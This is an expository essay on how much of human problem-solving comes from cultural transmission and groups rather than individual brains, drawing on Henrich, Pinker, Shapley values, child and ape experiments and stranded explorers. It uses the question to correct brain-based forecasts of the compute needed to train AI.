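# Estimating how much of human problem-solving is done by social groups rather than individual brains

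## What it means for a group to do cognitive work

People seldom solve a hard problem by their own reasoning alone. An engineer designing a bridge shares the work with colleagues and uses mathematics that people developed centuries ago, learned from a teacher. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists disagree about how much of human ability comes from other people and how much from the individual brain. Cognitive work here means finding, checking, storing and applying information to solve a problem. A group does cognitive work when a solution depends on more than one person doing these things, even if they live in different places or centuries.

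### A toaster from raw materials

In late 2008 Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, decided to make an electric toaster starting from ore and oil. He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart to use as a pattern. In *The Toaster Project*, Thwaites (2011) counted 157 parts, or 404 counting each strand of copper wire and each capacitor layer separately, and at least 38 materials. He cut the materials to five (steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel) and still spent nine months and £1,187.54, travelling 1,900 miles around the United Kingdom.

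Thwaites's first furnace was a dustbin with a leaf blower for bellows, and the lump of metal it produced shattered under the hammer. He got workable iron only after switching to a microwave oven, he told Machine Design (*A toast to reverse engineering*). A plastic case he made from potato starch cracked. In Science Friday's radio interview *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011), he said the finished toaster worked for about five seconds before the heating element melted.

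He had a great deal of help, including Wikipedia, a professor of mineral processing, a sixteenth-century treatise on metals, a train to the iron mine and the use of a wire-making machine. He came to think that nobody can really make anything "from scratch".

The help came in three distinct forms. The first is teaching and imitation, in which one person learns a skill or fact from another, as with the professor's advice or the old woodcuts of peasants shovelling ore into a fire pit. The second is division of labour among people working at the same time. Miners, train drivers and chemical engineers each know part of what a toaster requires, and none needs to know the rest. The third is accumulation over generations. People have smelted metals for thousands of years and made plastics for about a century, and at every stage newcomers began where earlier workers had left off.

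Teaching passes accumulated knowledge from one generation to the next, so teaching and accumulation are easy to confuse. Each form of help is easier to distinguish by considering what would happen without it. Without teaching, people would inherit furnaces and have to guess how to run them. Without a division of labour, a person could still learn smelting from a master, but would have little time left for mica and nickel. Without accumulation, people would still have teachers and colleagues, but those teachers and colleagues would know only what they had found out in their own lifetimes.

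Thwaites's toaster is a poor measure of a group's cognitive work. He paid about 300 times the shop price, but much of that gap comes from machinery and mass production, which save muscle and materials as well as thought. Some of his failures came from lack of practice and equipment. He also learned from others that toasters are possible and that iron comes out of rock, and his spending doesn't reflect how much that knowledge helped him.

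### Cumulative culture

Many animals learn from one another. Meerkat pups, for instance, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no later meerkat improves on the method. Humans also improve on what they copy, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone invents a crude tool, others copy it, someone later improves it, others copy the improvement, and the tool does not revert to the cruder version.

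In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) give four conditions for the process. An individual or group must come up with a new or altered behaviour. Others must pick it up by social learning. The change must improve performance on some measure. The cycle must then repeat, so that improvements follow one another. Fashions in first names don't qualify, because names spread by copying and change over time without getting better.

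Those conditions are fairly undemanding. A travel route that becomes more direct over time could meet them, even though a single clever traveller might have found it. The researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set a stricter standard for cumulative culture, which requires knowledge and technique to build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent alone. This standard matters for estimating society's contribution because it separates saving people time from giving them things they would otherwise never have.

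Human traditions also branch, and people in one tradition borrow from others, which makes the build-up faster and harder to trace. In one of Mesoudi and Thornton's examples, shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges that smiths had developed for cathedral and castle doors.

### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that the pace at which knowledge builds up depends on the population. They define a collective brain as a population whose members learn from one another and so produce innovations together. They compare people to neurons because an invention does not depend on any particular genius, just as a thought does not depend on any particular neuron. In their account, new ideas come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of ideas that different people already hold.

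"Innovation in the Collective Brain" names three factors that drive the rate of innovation. Sociality is how large and interconnected the population is. Transmission fidelity is how accurately learners reproduce what they copy. Transmission variance is how widely the learners' results differ.

Henrich's 2004 model shows how the drivers interact. For example, apprentice bow-makers might all copy the most skilled master they can find. Copying is hard, so the typical apprentice ends up less skilled than the master by an amount Henrich labels α. The apprentices also vary in skill, with a spread he labels β, and one or two may surpass the master through a lucky slip or a good idea. The next generation copies the best apprentice, so skill rises over time if that apprentice is better than the master and falls otherwise.

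Higher fidelity means a smaller α, so the apprentices start closer to the master's level. Higher variance means a larger β, which produces more bad bows as well as more excellent ones, but the bad bows do the population little harm as long as nobody copies them. More sociality means more apprentices and more masters within reach, which improves the odds that somebody does unusually well, though how much population size matters in practice is an empirical question. A community can therefore lose a technique by becoming too small or too isolated, even if none of its members becomes less intelligent.

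The effect of each driver depends on the others. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect high fidelity alone to give only incremental improvements, and high variance alone to give many ideas, most of them bad. Very dense connections can do harm, since everyone may copy the same leading solution, leaving little variety. On an easy task, which anyone can copy perfectly or work out alone, adding more people may make little difference.

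The bow-maker model has no specialists; every apprentice tries to learn the whole craft. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) account for specialists with a historical conjecture. Human skulls stopped expanding roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier, probably because babies with bigger heads are dangerous to deliver, but useful knowledge kept growing. Communities could use more of that knowledge by dividing it among their members.

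Muthukrishna and Henrich also hold that the collective makes its members cleverer, because people pick up the finished products of other people's thinking and then think with them. Numbers are the clearest case. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many". A child who has learned Hindu-Arabic numerals, fractions and a little algebra can solve problems that the ablest adult in such a society could not have solved, without having a better brain. Physical inventions work similarly. Once people had wheels on carts, they had the concept of a wheel and could use it in mills and clocks.

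Henrich and Muthukrishna use "cleverer" to mean better at solving the problems one's own society poses, regardless of the brain's raw power. They also treat IQ scores as largely a measure of access to a society's stock of knowledge and mental habits, a claim they called controversial in 2016. The narrower point about numerals does not depend on that claim, and it already makes it hard to measure what people can do unaided, because a mathematician working alone still uses algebra learned from others.

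### The case for individual intelligence

Groups still need individuals to come up with new ideas. Mesoudi and Thornton's list begins with a new behaviour, which they say typically comes from an individual learning without help from others. In a line quoted in *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, the biologists Lehmann, Feldman and Kaeuffer likened innovation in culture to mutation in biology, since without it there is nothing to pass on. Random copying errors can supply some novelty, but they probably did not produce the electric heating element.

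The psychologist Steven Pinker has given the fullest statement of the view that individual intelligence comes first. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argued that humans live by cause-and-effect reasoning. They use mental models of objects, animals, plants and other people to devise tools and traps on the spot, then test and adjust the results within a single lifetime. Prey animals can improve their defences only over many generations of natural selection, so they cannot keep up. One of his illustrations comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoke out an armadillo. They had dug several holes and missed the burrow each time. One man then tore down a vine, knotted the end, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They marked the spot, dug there and found the animal. Pinker grants that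 earlier generations had handed down part of the technique, but the hunters improvised the rest.

A result from the other camp strengthens this case. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) consider a population in which copying has only one advantage, that it takes less effort than finding things out. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have studied the world directly, so they do just as well with less effort, and copying spreads. Copiers then begin to copy one another, and their information goes out of date as the environment changes. Copying stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort, which leaves the population on average no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. Boyd and colleagues aim this argument at Pinker's allies, who had treated culture as a way of sharing out the effort of invention.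 But it also means that copying doesn't benefit a population unless it leads to more or better discovery.

Boyd and colleagues think that it does, for three reasons. People can work things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. They can start from an inherited design and make small changes, which are more likely to succeed than large ones. They can also compare several teachers and combine what the successful ones do. All three require some judgement, though Boyd and colleagues say the last requires only enough intelligence to tell better teachers from worse. Muthukrishna and Henrich list "smart ancestors", those who were good at learning alone, among the conditions that make a take-off of cumulative culture more likely. The lucky discoverers they describe also needed prepared minds. Charles Goodyear, for example, already knew what was wrong with rubber when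 some of it touched a hot stove.

The strong version of the individual view is that accumulation needs people who can invent, understand and judge, and that a population without them would have nothing worth copying. Understanding seems the weakest of these three requirements. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, cites traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to corn meal. The ash releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease, but cooks told interviewers that adding it was simply their custom. Invention and judgement are harder to do without. Simultaneous discoveries, such as Newton's and Leibniz's calculus, show that a particular genius is replaceable, but not that just anyone could have been the replacement. Muthukrishna and Henrich raise this difficulty themselves.

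Boyd and colleagues use the development of the kayak rudder to support their side, but it could support either. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters found that their kayaks veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed, and then fixed a half-submerged plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their versions below the waterline, where the plates turned out to work. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Much of this development came from accident and copying, but Reimer saw the problem and borrowed a principle to solve it, and the younger men noticed that their botched rudders were an improvement.

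Both camps accept that people need brains and culture together, but they disagree about which one explains the outcome. The answer depends on what is being compared. Individual intelligence may explain why humans and not meerkats began to accumulate technology, but it cannot explain much of the difference between a Stone Age toolkit and a modern one if brains stopped growing so long ago. Asking what share of an achievement belongs to each is a bit like asking what share of a field's area comes from its width, though one can sensibly ask how much larger the field would be if it were wider.

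### Computation, training and the forecasters' interest

Cognitive work can be put on the same scale as computing by expressing it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

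Most current AI systems consist largely of a huge set of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. In the basic procedure, a computer runs an example through the system, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each of the many repetitions requires arithmetic, so engineers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The examples are called training data. For language systems, they are largely text that people wrote, including books, web pages and computer code, along with a growing amount that other AI systems produced.

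Some forecasters estimate the computation needed to train an AI with human abilities by counting the operations one brain performs between birth and adulthood. That count leaves out the society that taught that person language, numerals and trades, and Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that human brilliance comes from sharing such knowledge and not from "raw computational capacities". If they are even half right, the omission could be large, although training data contain much of the same knowledge, which would make it smaller.

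## Choosing a measure of the group's contribution

Before correcting a brain-based forecast for society's help, a forecaster has to decide how to measure that help. For example, when an engineer uses calculus to work out the load on a bridge, the forecaster could measure the contribution of calculus by how much worse the engineer would do without it, how many hours mathematicians spent developing it, how long the engineer would need to reinvent it, or how many engineers without it would have to try before one of them got the answer. All four measures are reasonable, but they can give answers that differ by orders of magnitude.

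### Four measures

Removal loss is the drop in performance when people lose a social input. Calculating it requires scores on the same task with and without the input. The score without it is harder to get, because people who lose one source of help usually turn to another. For example, an engineer without calculus might test a scale model or add more steel. Removal loss suits decisions about a single input, such as whether to close a library. Experimenters can often measure it directly by keeping some subjects from seeing or talking to the others.

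Removal losses mislead when people add them together. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019), an essay on how donors and charities should claim credit, describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of benefit. The project fails if either gift is missing, so each donor's removal loss is 15 and the losses add up to 30, twice the project's benefit. The sum can also be too low. If either Newton or Leibniz were removed, the other would still have invented calculus, so their removal losses add up to zero.

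Upstream work is all the earlier cognitive work a result depends on, including failed attempts. Its natural unit is the person-hour. Counting those hours requires knowing who worked, for how long, and where to stop tracing back, but good records are rare. Wikipedia is an exception because its software records the time of every edit. Judging by those timestamps, volunteers had put about 41 million hours into the English edition by April 2012. That total leaves out much of the time they spent checking facts in books, and all of the research that went into the books.

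This is the right measure of how much work historically went into an achievement. It is a poor guide to how much work the achievement required, because it counts both Newton's and Leibniz's hours on calculus, although either man's would have been enough. Those hours also contributed to satellites and insurance tables, so attributing all of them to one bridge overstates its share.

Replacement cost is the work needed to derive a piece of knowledge again without having received it. It measures what the recipients were spared, which makes it useful for asking whether a person or a machine could manage without an inheritance. One must specify who would do the deriving and what they may keep. Someone who knows that a general method for finding areas exists has a head start, much as Thwaites did from knowing that iron comes out of rock. Replacement cost is often lower than upstream work, because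 a rediscoverer need not repeat the duplicated effort. It could also be higher, if the original discovery was a stroke of luck like Goodyear's rubber on the stove. Hardly anyone can run the test, so most figures for it are guesses. (Computer scientists have a formal relative of this measure, logical depth, which is roughly the running time needed to produce an object from its shortest description.)

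Equivalent individuals are the number of independent solo workers who would match a group's success rate. A formula calculates this number from the success rates of the group and of solo workers on the same task with the same time limit. The measure works well for puzzles with a clear right answer, but badly when solo workers almost never succeed, because a small error in their success rate can change the result enormously. If nobody ever succeeds alone, no number of solo workers is enough. The measure also assumes that solo workers fail independently, but a thousand engineers from the same school may all get stuck at the same step.

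### Why "what percentage is social?" has no single answer

In a Boston Review article arguing for a basic income, the economist Herbert Simon compared the richest nations with the poorest and concluded that social capital, by which he mostly meant stored knowledge, produces at least about 90 percent of income in countries like the United States. On that estimate, a 70 percent tax would leave people with about three times what they had really earned.

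Simon estimates a removal loss by using a poor country to represent a rich one that has lost its knowledge. The comparison is rough because poor countries also have schools and algebra, so it removes only part of the culture, and because rich countries have more roads and machines, which Simon does not separate out. A more serious problem is that Simon treats the remaining 10 percent as the individuals' own share. If every American stopped working, income would fall by nearly 100 percent, so by the same method individuals contribute almost all of it.

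A small invented example shows what has gone wrong. Suppose people attempt some task and score as follows.

| | Without culture | With culture |
|---|---|---|
| Without a brain | 0 | 0 |
| With a brain | 2 | 10 |

The top right cell represents culture without a brain, like a library with no readers. Removing culture lowers the score from 10 to 2, a loss of 80 percent, and removing the brain lowers it to 0, a loss of 100 percent. The losses add up to 180 percent because 8 of the 10 points require both brain and culture, so removing either one loses all 8.

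One can still insist on shares that add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the best-known way of doing so in 1951. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds:

- If the brain arrives first, it adds 2, and culture then adds 8.
- If culture arrives first, it adds 0, and the brain then adds 10.

The Shapley value is each contributor's added score, averaged over the possible orders. The brain gets (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points and culture gets (8 + 0) / 2 = 4. This is the same as giving the brain the 2 points it can score alone and dividing the joint 8 points equally between the two.

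That equal split is an assumption. In the history of the species, brains came first, so culture would get 8 points. For a child born today, culture is already there, so the child's brain would get all 10. Shapley's formula gives these two orders equal weight. Sempere defends this by pointing out that only Shapley's formula has three properties that a fair division should have: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the order of arrival makes no difference. This is a good argument about fairness, but a forecaster isn't dividing credit, and fairness has no bearing on how a brain would perform without culture.

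The shares also depend on how we group the contributors, even when the scores in the table stay the same. If we count "culture" as two things, language and written numerals, and the extra 8 points require both, three contributors split those points. The brain's share then falls from 6 to about 4.7, and culture's rises from 4 to about 5.3. If we split culture into ten necessary parts, the brain's share falls to about 2.7. Sempere found the same effect in a made-up vaccination campaign, where a charity's share dropped from 250,000 people to about 45,000 once the government counted as ten agencies.

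A ratio avoids most of this. In the example, we can say that culture multiplies the brain's score by five without deciding how to assign credit for the 10 points. Ratios also distinguish large losses more clearly than percentages do. Losing 90 percent of the score when culture is removed sounds similar to losing 99.9 percent, but the first is a tenfold difference and the second a thousandfold one.

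### The same problem with genes and environment

Biologists have argued for decades over how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the difficulty with two men building a wall, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If both men lay bricks, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting how many each one laid. But if one man only makes mortar for his partner to use, it makes no sense to measure their shares by comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick.

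The usual way to avoid this problem is to ask about differences between individuals instead. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within some population, that is associated with genetic variation. This is different from the proportion of the trait that genes cause. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers. Genes play a large part in people having five on each hand, but much of the variation in the number comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

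The same mistake is possible with culture. In a country where every child had identical schooling, schooling would explain none of the differences in arithmetic scores, even if nobody could have learned long division without it. Lewontin argued that a breakdown of the variation by cause holds only for the population and circumstances in which it was measured. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna apply this to culture, arguing that the rates at which a society innovates and spreads its innovations affect heritability estimates.

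The estimates also depend on which terms the model includes. The simplest model adds a genetic term to an environmental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a fuller model, with a term for genes whose effect depends on the environment and another for genes and environments that tend to go together, as when tall, athletic children get more basketball coaching. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, standard estimates of the heritability of IQ range from 0.5 to 0.8, but they fall to between 0.29 and 0.42 when the model allows for parents passing culture to their children.

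Northcott accepts Lewontin's conclusion and calls the analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the relative strength of causes, but not everyone agrees. Egeland (2022), in *Heritability and Etiology*, argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that the link between genetic differences and differences in the trait is at least partly causal. That seems right, but a forecaster already knows that both brains and culture matter and wants to know how much each one matters.

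Lewontin preferred a norm of reaction, a chart of how each genotype develops in each environment. The table of brain and culture scores is a small chart of this kind, and it contains more information than any percentage calculated from it. But researchers can rarely fill in such a chart for complex human traits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for genes. The same is true for culture, because it would be unethical to raise a child without any.

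### Average and marginal contributions

The contribution of a whole society is very different from the contribution of one more member. Suppose 1,000 researchers make 500 discoveries a year, an average contribution of 0.5 each. If hiring another 100 raises the total to 520, the marginal contribution, meaning the gain per extra researcher, is only 0.2 discoveries.

Members' marginal contributions can add up to zero even when the group accounts for the whole benefit. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a job worth 100 units of benefit and several qualified applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant has a marginal contribution of zero because someone else would take the job in their absence, but without any of them the organisation would lose all 100 units.

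Science may be somewhat like this. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes work in which researchers could use measurements of a field's publications to predict which papers would appear as "twins", nearly simultaneous discoveries by people working independently. If a discovery has a twin on the way, losing one discoverer does little more than delay it. This doesn't show that every discovery has a twin, or that the field as a whole contributes little.

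The right measure depends on the forecast. Correcting the lifetime anchor (the estimate based on one brain's computation up to adulthood) requires the whole contribution, which is the difference between a brain with everything it inherits and a brain with nothing. The marginal figure would be far too small, since removing one stranger from the world makes almost no difference to what a child can learn. Estimating what a laboratory would gain from a few more researchers, human or artificial, requires the marginal figure. The average would be too high if the newcomers duplicate existing work. For a very large addition, such as ten times as many researchers, a forecaster has to know how the gain changes as researchers are added, which neither the marginal nor the average figure shows.

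### Counting inherited knowledge once

Teachers inherit their knowledge too, so it is easy to count the same work more than once. Suppose, for illustration, that inventing calculus took 50,000 hours and that each teacher took 200 hours to pass it on. After a chain of twelve teachers, the total work behind the latest pupil's knowledge is 50,000 + 12 × 200, or 52,400 hours. Counting the 50,000 hours again for every teacher would give more than 600,000.

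Counting the invention once, and then adding only what each person contributed afterwards, such as hours of explaining and correcting or a better proof, avoids double counting. Removal losses can also be counted more than once. "Schooling", "books" and "the mathematical tradition" overlap heavily, so adding up the losses from removing each one would count calculus three times.

### Four choices to make before looking for data

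1. Name the task, and say what counts as success. "Doing mathematics" is too vague to measure, but "finding the area under this curve to three decimal places" is fine.
2. Describe the solo baseline, meaning what a person achieves without help or inherited knowledge. Most experimental subjects who "work alone" have had years of schooling, so a comparison with them captures the help of teammates and leaves out nearly all of culture.
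3. Fix the time span. Over an afternoon the social contribution is mostly conversation, while over a thousand years it is mostly accumulation.
4. Pick the unit. Person-hours convert into computation fairly easily, given a figure for how much computing a brain does in an hour. Test scores do not.

For the bridge, the task might be to calculate the load to within 5 percent. The solo baseline might be an adult who can count and measure but has never encountered algebra, and who has a forty-year working life to spend on the problem. The unit would be person-hours. With these choices, the forecaster needs to estimate how many person-hours it would take to replace the group's contribution, and can ignore any study that reports only the share of variation in test scores.

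## What a person gains from teaching and imitation

Nobody knows what an adult who had learned nothing from anyone could do. The few children who have grown up in near isolation also suffered severe neglect, which is itself harmful, so they are poor evidence of what people could do without learning from others. Researchers instead compare toddlers with apes, withhold a particular solution from people who were otherwise raised normally, or limit what a teacher may do. These methods remove different parts of what people learn from others, but none removes all of it.

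When a task has a clear right answer, researchers can measure the gain from help by giving the task to two groups, one that has had help and one that has had no chance to learn the solution. The gain is the success rate of the helped group within the time limit, divided by that of the other group.

Low success rates are hard to measure, though. If none of 30 people solves a problem alone, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, since a rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of people tested. To be fairly sure that fewer than one person in a thousand could solve it alone, an experimenter would have to test about 3,000 people and see them all fail.

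### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what an experimenter was trying and failing to do.

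The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got 59 percent. On the social tests, the children scored 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The gap was widest for learning from a demonstration, where the children scored 86 percent, the chimpanzees 10 and the orangutans 7. The chimpanzees were far better than the children at using a stick to get an out-of-reach reward (74 percent against 23).

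If human brains were simply better at everything, the children should have led by similar margins on both kinds of test. Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

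Their data don't fully support that conclusion. The children had already spent two and a half years around other people. They were also much younger than the chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average, and children's reasoning about space and causes might keep improving with age even without much teaching. Although the averages were equal, children beat both ape species on three of the four causal tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the human speciality could be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's view, which puts cause-and-effect reasoning first.

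Apes raised in human homes provide the opposite comparison, since they are exposed to human culture but lack a human brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee named Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to spoken phrases, but she never spoke. Keith and Catherine Hayes later spent years trying to teach another chimpanzee, Viki, to talk, and she learned to say about four words.

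Critics of the cultural account can fairly point out that the human infant learned to talk while Gua, a chimpanzee raised in the same household, did not. But cultural theorists would expect this result too, because they already hold that humans evolved to learn from others in ways that apes did not. Gua's case shows that a human upbringing doesn't produce speech without a human brain, but it doesn't show how much that brain could achieve without the upbringing.

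### A puzzle box and its missing control group

Another approach is to give people a problem they have never seen and test whether help matters. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) built a box with three stages for *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Pushing a door sideways gave access to a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grape for the animals, and stickers of increasing size for the children.

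After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. After 53 hours, none of the capuchin monkeys had reached it. Fifteen of the 35 children aged three and four, who were in eight groups, reached it within two and a half hours.

The children gave one another instructions ("push that button there"), copied one another and handed over stickers they had won. Each of the 15 who reached the third stage had been given instructions or stickers, or had mostly copied other children. None of the 11 children without such support got past the second stage. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were critical to success at the highest level.

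Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, give good reasons not to treat those 11 children as a solo baseline. The children could still watch the others, they had to compete for the box, and perhaps nobody helped them because they showed no interest in it. As a control, Reindl and colleagues therefore gave the same box to 35 children of similar age, one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each, and nine reached the third stage.

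That puts the solo rate at 26 percent, against 43 percent in groups, a ratio of about 1.7. In samples of this size the difference could easily be chance, and the groups also had more time. The groups' advantage was clearer at the first stage, which 27 of the children in groups opened, compared with only 16 of the solitary children. Company may have made children keener to try. An estimate based on the 2012 experiment alone would have put the solo rate at zero and the ratio at infinity.

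Later work has narrowed the gap with apes a little. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to work a puzzle box. Fourteen others then learned to work it, having failed for three months with all the necessary materials at hand. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most chimpanzees kept using a laborious technique after seeing a better one, but switched once the experimenters made the old technique much less efficient. So chimpanzees can learn things from others that they don't easily discover on their own, though they may need a strong reason to change their habits.

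### Copying a hook and inventing one

Developmental psychologists use a simpler task to separate invention from copying. A child has to use a straight pipe cleaner to get a small bucket containing a sticker out of a tall, narrow tube. The solution is to bend the end of the pipe cleaner into a hook. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) found that children aged four to seven would choose a ready-made hook, but that three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. Only 7 percent of four- to five-year-olds and 36 percent of five- to six-year-olds made a hook unaided. After an adult showed them how, almost all the children could make one.

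In *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014) gave children help in two steps. Each child first had a minute alone with the materials. Children who failed saw a finished hook and had another 30 seconds. Those who failed again watched the experimenter bend a hook and had a last minute to try. The figures show the percentage who had succeeded by the end of each step, among the 53 children whom the researchers could test again later.

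| | Alone | After seeing a hook | After watching someone bend one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–5 (28 children) | 0 | 32 | 68 |
| Ages 5–6 (25 children) | 16 | 52 | 76 |

Roughly half of the gain came from seeing the finished hook, before anyone had shown the children how to make it. Knowing what to aim for was worth about as much as knowing the technique. Anyone estimating a replacement cost therefore has to decide whether the rediscoverer gets to see the finished product. (No child had the extra time without a demonstration, so persistence may account for some of the gain.)

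Most of the children also remembered the solution three months later, when about 70 percent of each age group made a hook before anyone showed them how again. The researchers had no untaught group for comparison at that point, but being three months older can't explain much of the improvement, because the younger children were still younger than the older ones had been at the first test.

However, the demonstration taught the children one solution without making them better at inventing tools. Children who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner did not work out how to make one by joining pieces of wooden dowel. In an earlier experiment, learning to bend a hook did not make children more likely to straighten a bent pipe cleaner to push a ball out of a tube.

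Age changes the estimate greatly. Rawlings (2022) reports that in British studies about half of seven- to eight-year-olds succeeded alone, though almost a third of 11-year-olds still failed. The ratio of taught to untaught success therefore falls from ten or more at age four to about two at age seven or eight, partly because the taught rate cannot rise above 100 percent. Most adults would gain little from the demonstration. But adults have also seen many hooks in daily life, such as coat hooks, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of maturity.

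### Stone tools and practice

Tests of adults need a harder task. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) asked 184 adults to strike sharp flakes from flint with a hammerstone, a technique at least 2.5 million years old. Some learners saw only the flakes their tutor had made, while others could watch the tutor work. In the other three conditions, the tutor could also correct the learner's grip, correct it and gesture, or correct it, gesture and talk. Each learner had five minutes and then became a tutor, forming chains.

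The results for the first learner in each chain, whose tutor was a trained experimenter, were as follows.

| What the learner had | Usable flakes | Usable flakes per 100 blows |
|---|---|---|
| The finished flakes | 16 | 3 |
| A tutor to watch | 18 | 4 |
| Help with grip and a clear view | 20 | 6 |
| Gestures as well | 22 | 7 |
| Speech as well | 25 | 10 |

Watching someone make stone flakes helped learners little. When teachers could speak, each blow was at least three times as likely to produce a usable flake as it was for untaught people. But taught learners ended up with only about 60 percent more flakes, because the untaught made up for bad technique by hitting more often. Spoken teaching therefore improved performance by a factor of about 1.6 in total flakes, or at least 3 in flakes per blow.

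Neither figure is measured against a person working entirely alone. Even the learners without a tutor knew that someone could make flakes from the stone, had the right kind of hammer and had grown up in a modern society. Five minutes is also very short. Morgan and colleagues suspect that with more time the differences would grow at first and shrink only after long experience.

Gesture may matter more than speech in the teaching. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that learners did worse when their instructor could only speak than when the instructor could gesture, with or without speech.

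Even a good teacher can't replace practice. In *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, Stout and Hecht (2017) describe trainees in stone toolmaking who trained for an average of 167 hours over 22 months. Their understanding of the craft improved much more than their control of the hammer, which showed little improvement. Learners have to find out by trial how hard to hit a particular stone at a particular angle with their own arms. Stout and Hecht conclude that people acquire such skills by alternating between instruction and solitary practice, as apprentices do.

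### Stranded explorers

No experimenter can take away a lifetime's knowledge, but explorers have sometimes travelled to places where what they knew was useless. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain and a party of Americans, 27 in all and all experienced frontiersmen, set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. As Henrich tells it, their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the hooks, spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most survived on palm nuts, whose acid dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

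All 129 men of Sir John Franklin's British expedition died in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, many of them on or near King William Island, where Inuit families lived by hunting and fishing.

Henrich points out that Strain's men had large brains, language and every reason to cooperate, in a forest where monkeys thrive. Their failure is a problem for a strong version of Pinker's cognitive niche, in which people work out tools and traps on the spot. A defender of Pinker could reasonably reply that people need facts to reason from, and that the Yanomamö hunters who found the armadillo already knew about burrows and vines. But this implies that improvisation without inherited local knowledge may not keep people alive.

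As a natural experiment, these cases have serious confounds:

- Hungry, sick people think and work badly. By the time Strain's men most needed to invent something, they were in poor shape to do it.
- The Cuna had canoes already built and a lifetime's practice in using them, so the comparison mixes knowledge with equipment and physical skill.
- Franklin's crews were far larger than an Inuit hunting party. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed more than a hundred men there.
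- The explorers brought habits that could hurt them. Strain's men signalled with gunshots, which carry badly through forest, where the Cuna used low-pitched drums.
- Disasters make better stories than successes, so nobody knows how many lost travellers coped.

The last problem, and the most damaging for an estimate, is that the cases don't provide a survival rate for people without local knowledge, though they show that such knowledge can decide whether people live. Strain's own party would be a poor source for that rate, since 21 of its 27 members survived only because others rescued them.

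### Better brains or better learners

Stout and Hecht describe two kinds of explanation for human culture. In individual-cognition accounts such as Pinker's, rich cultures arose because humans evolved greater intelligence, which let them invent more and master harder ideas. In cultural accounts such as Henrich's, humans evolved to copy accurately and to understand what others are thinking, which let improvements accumulate.

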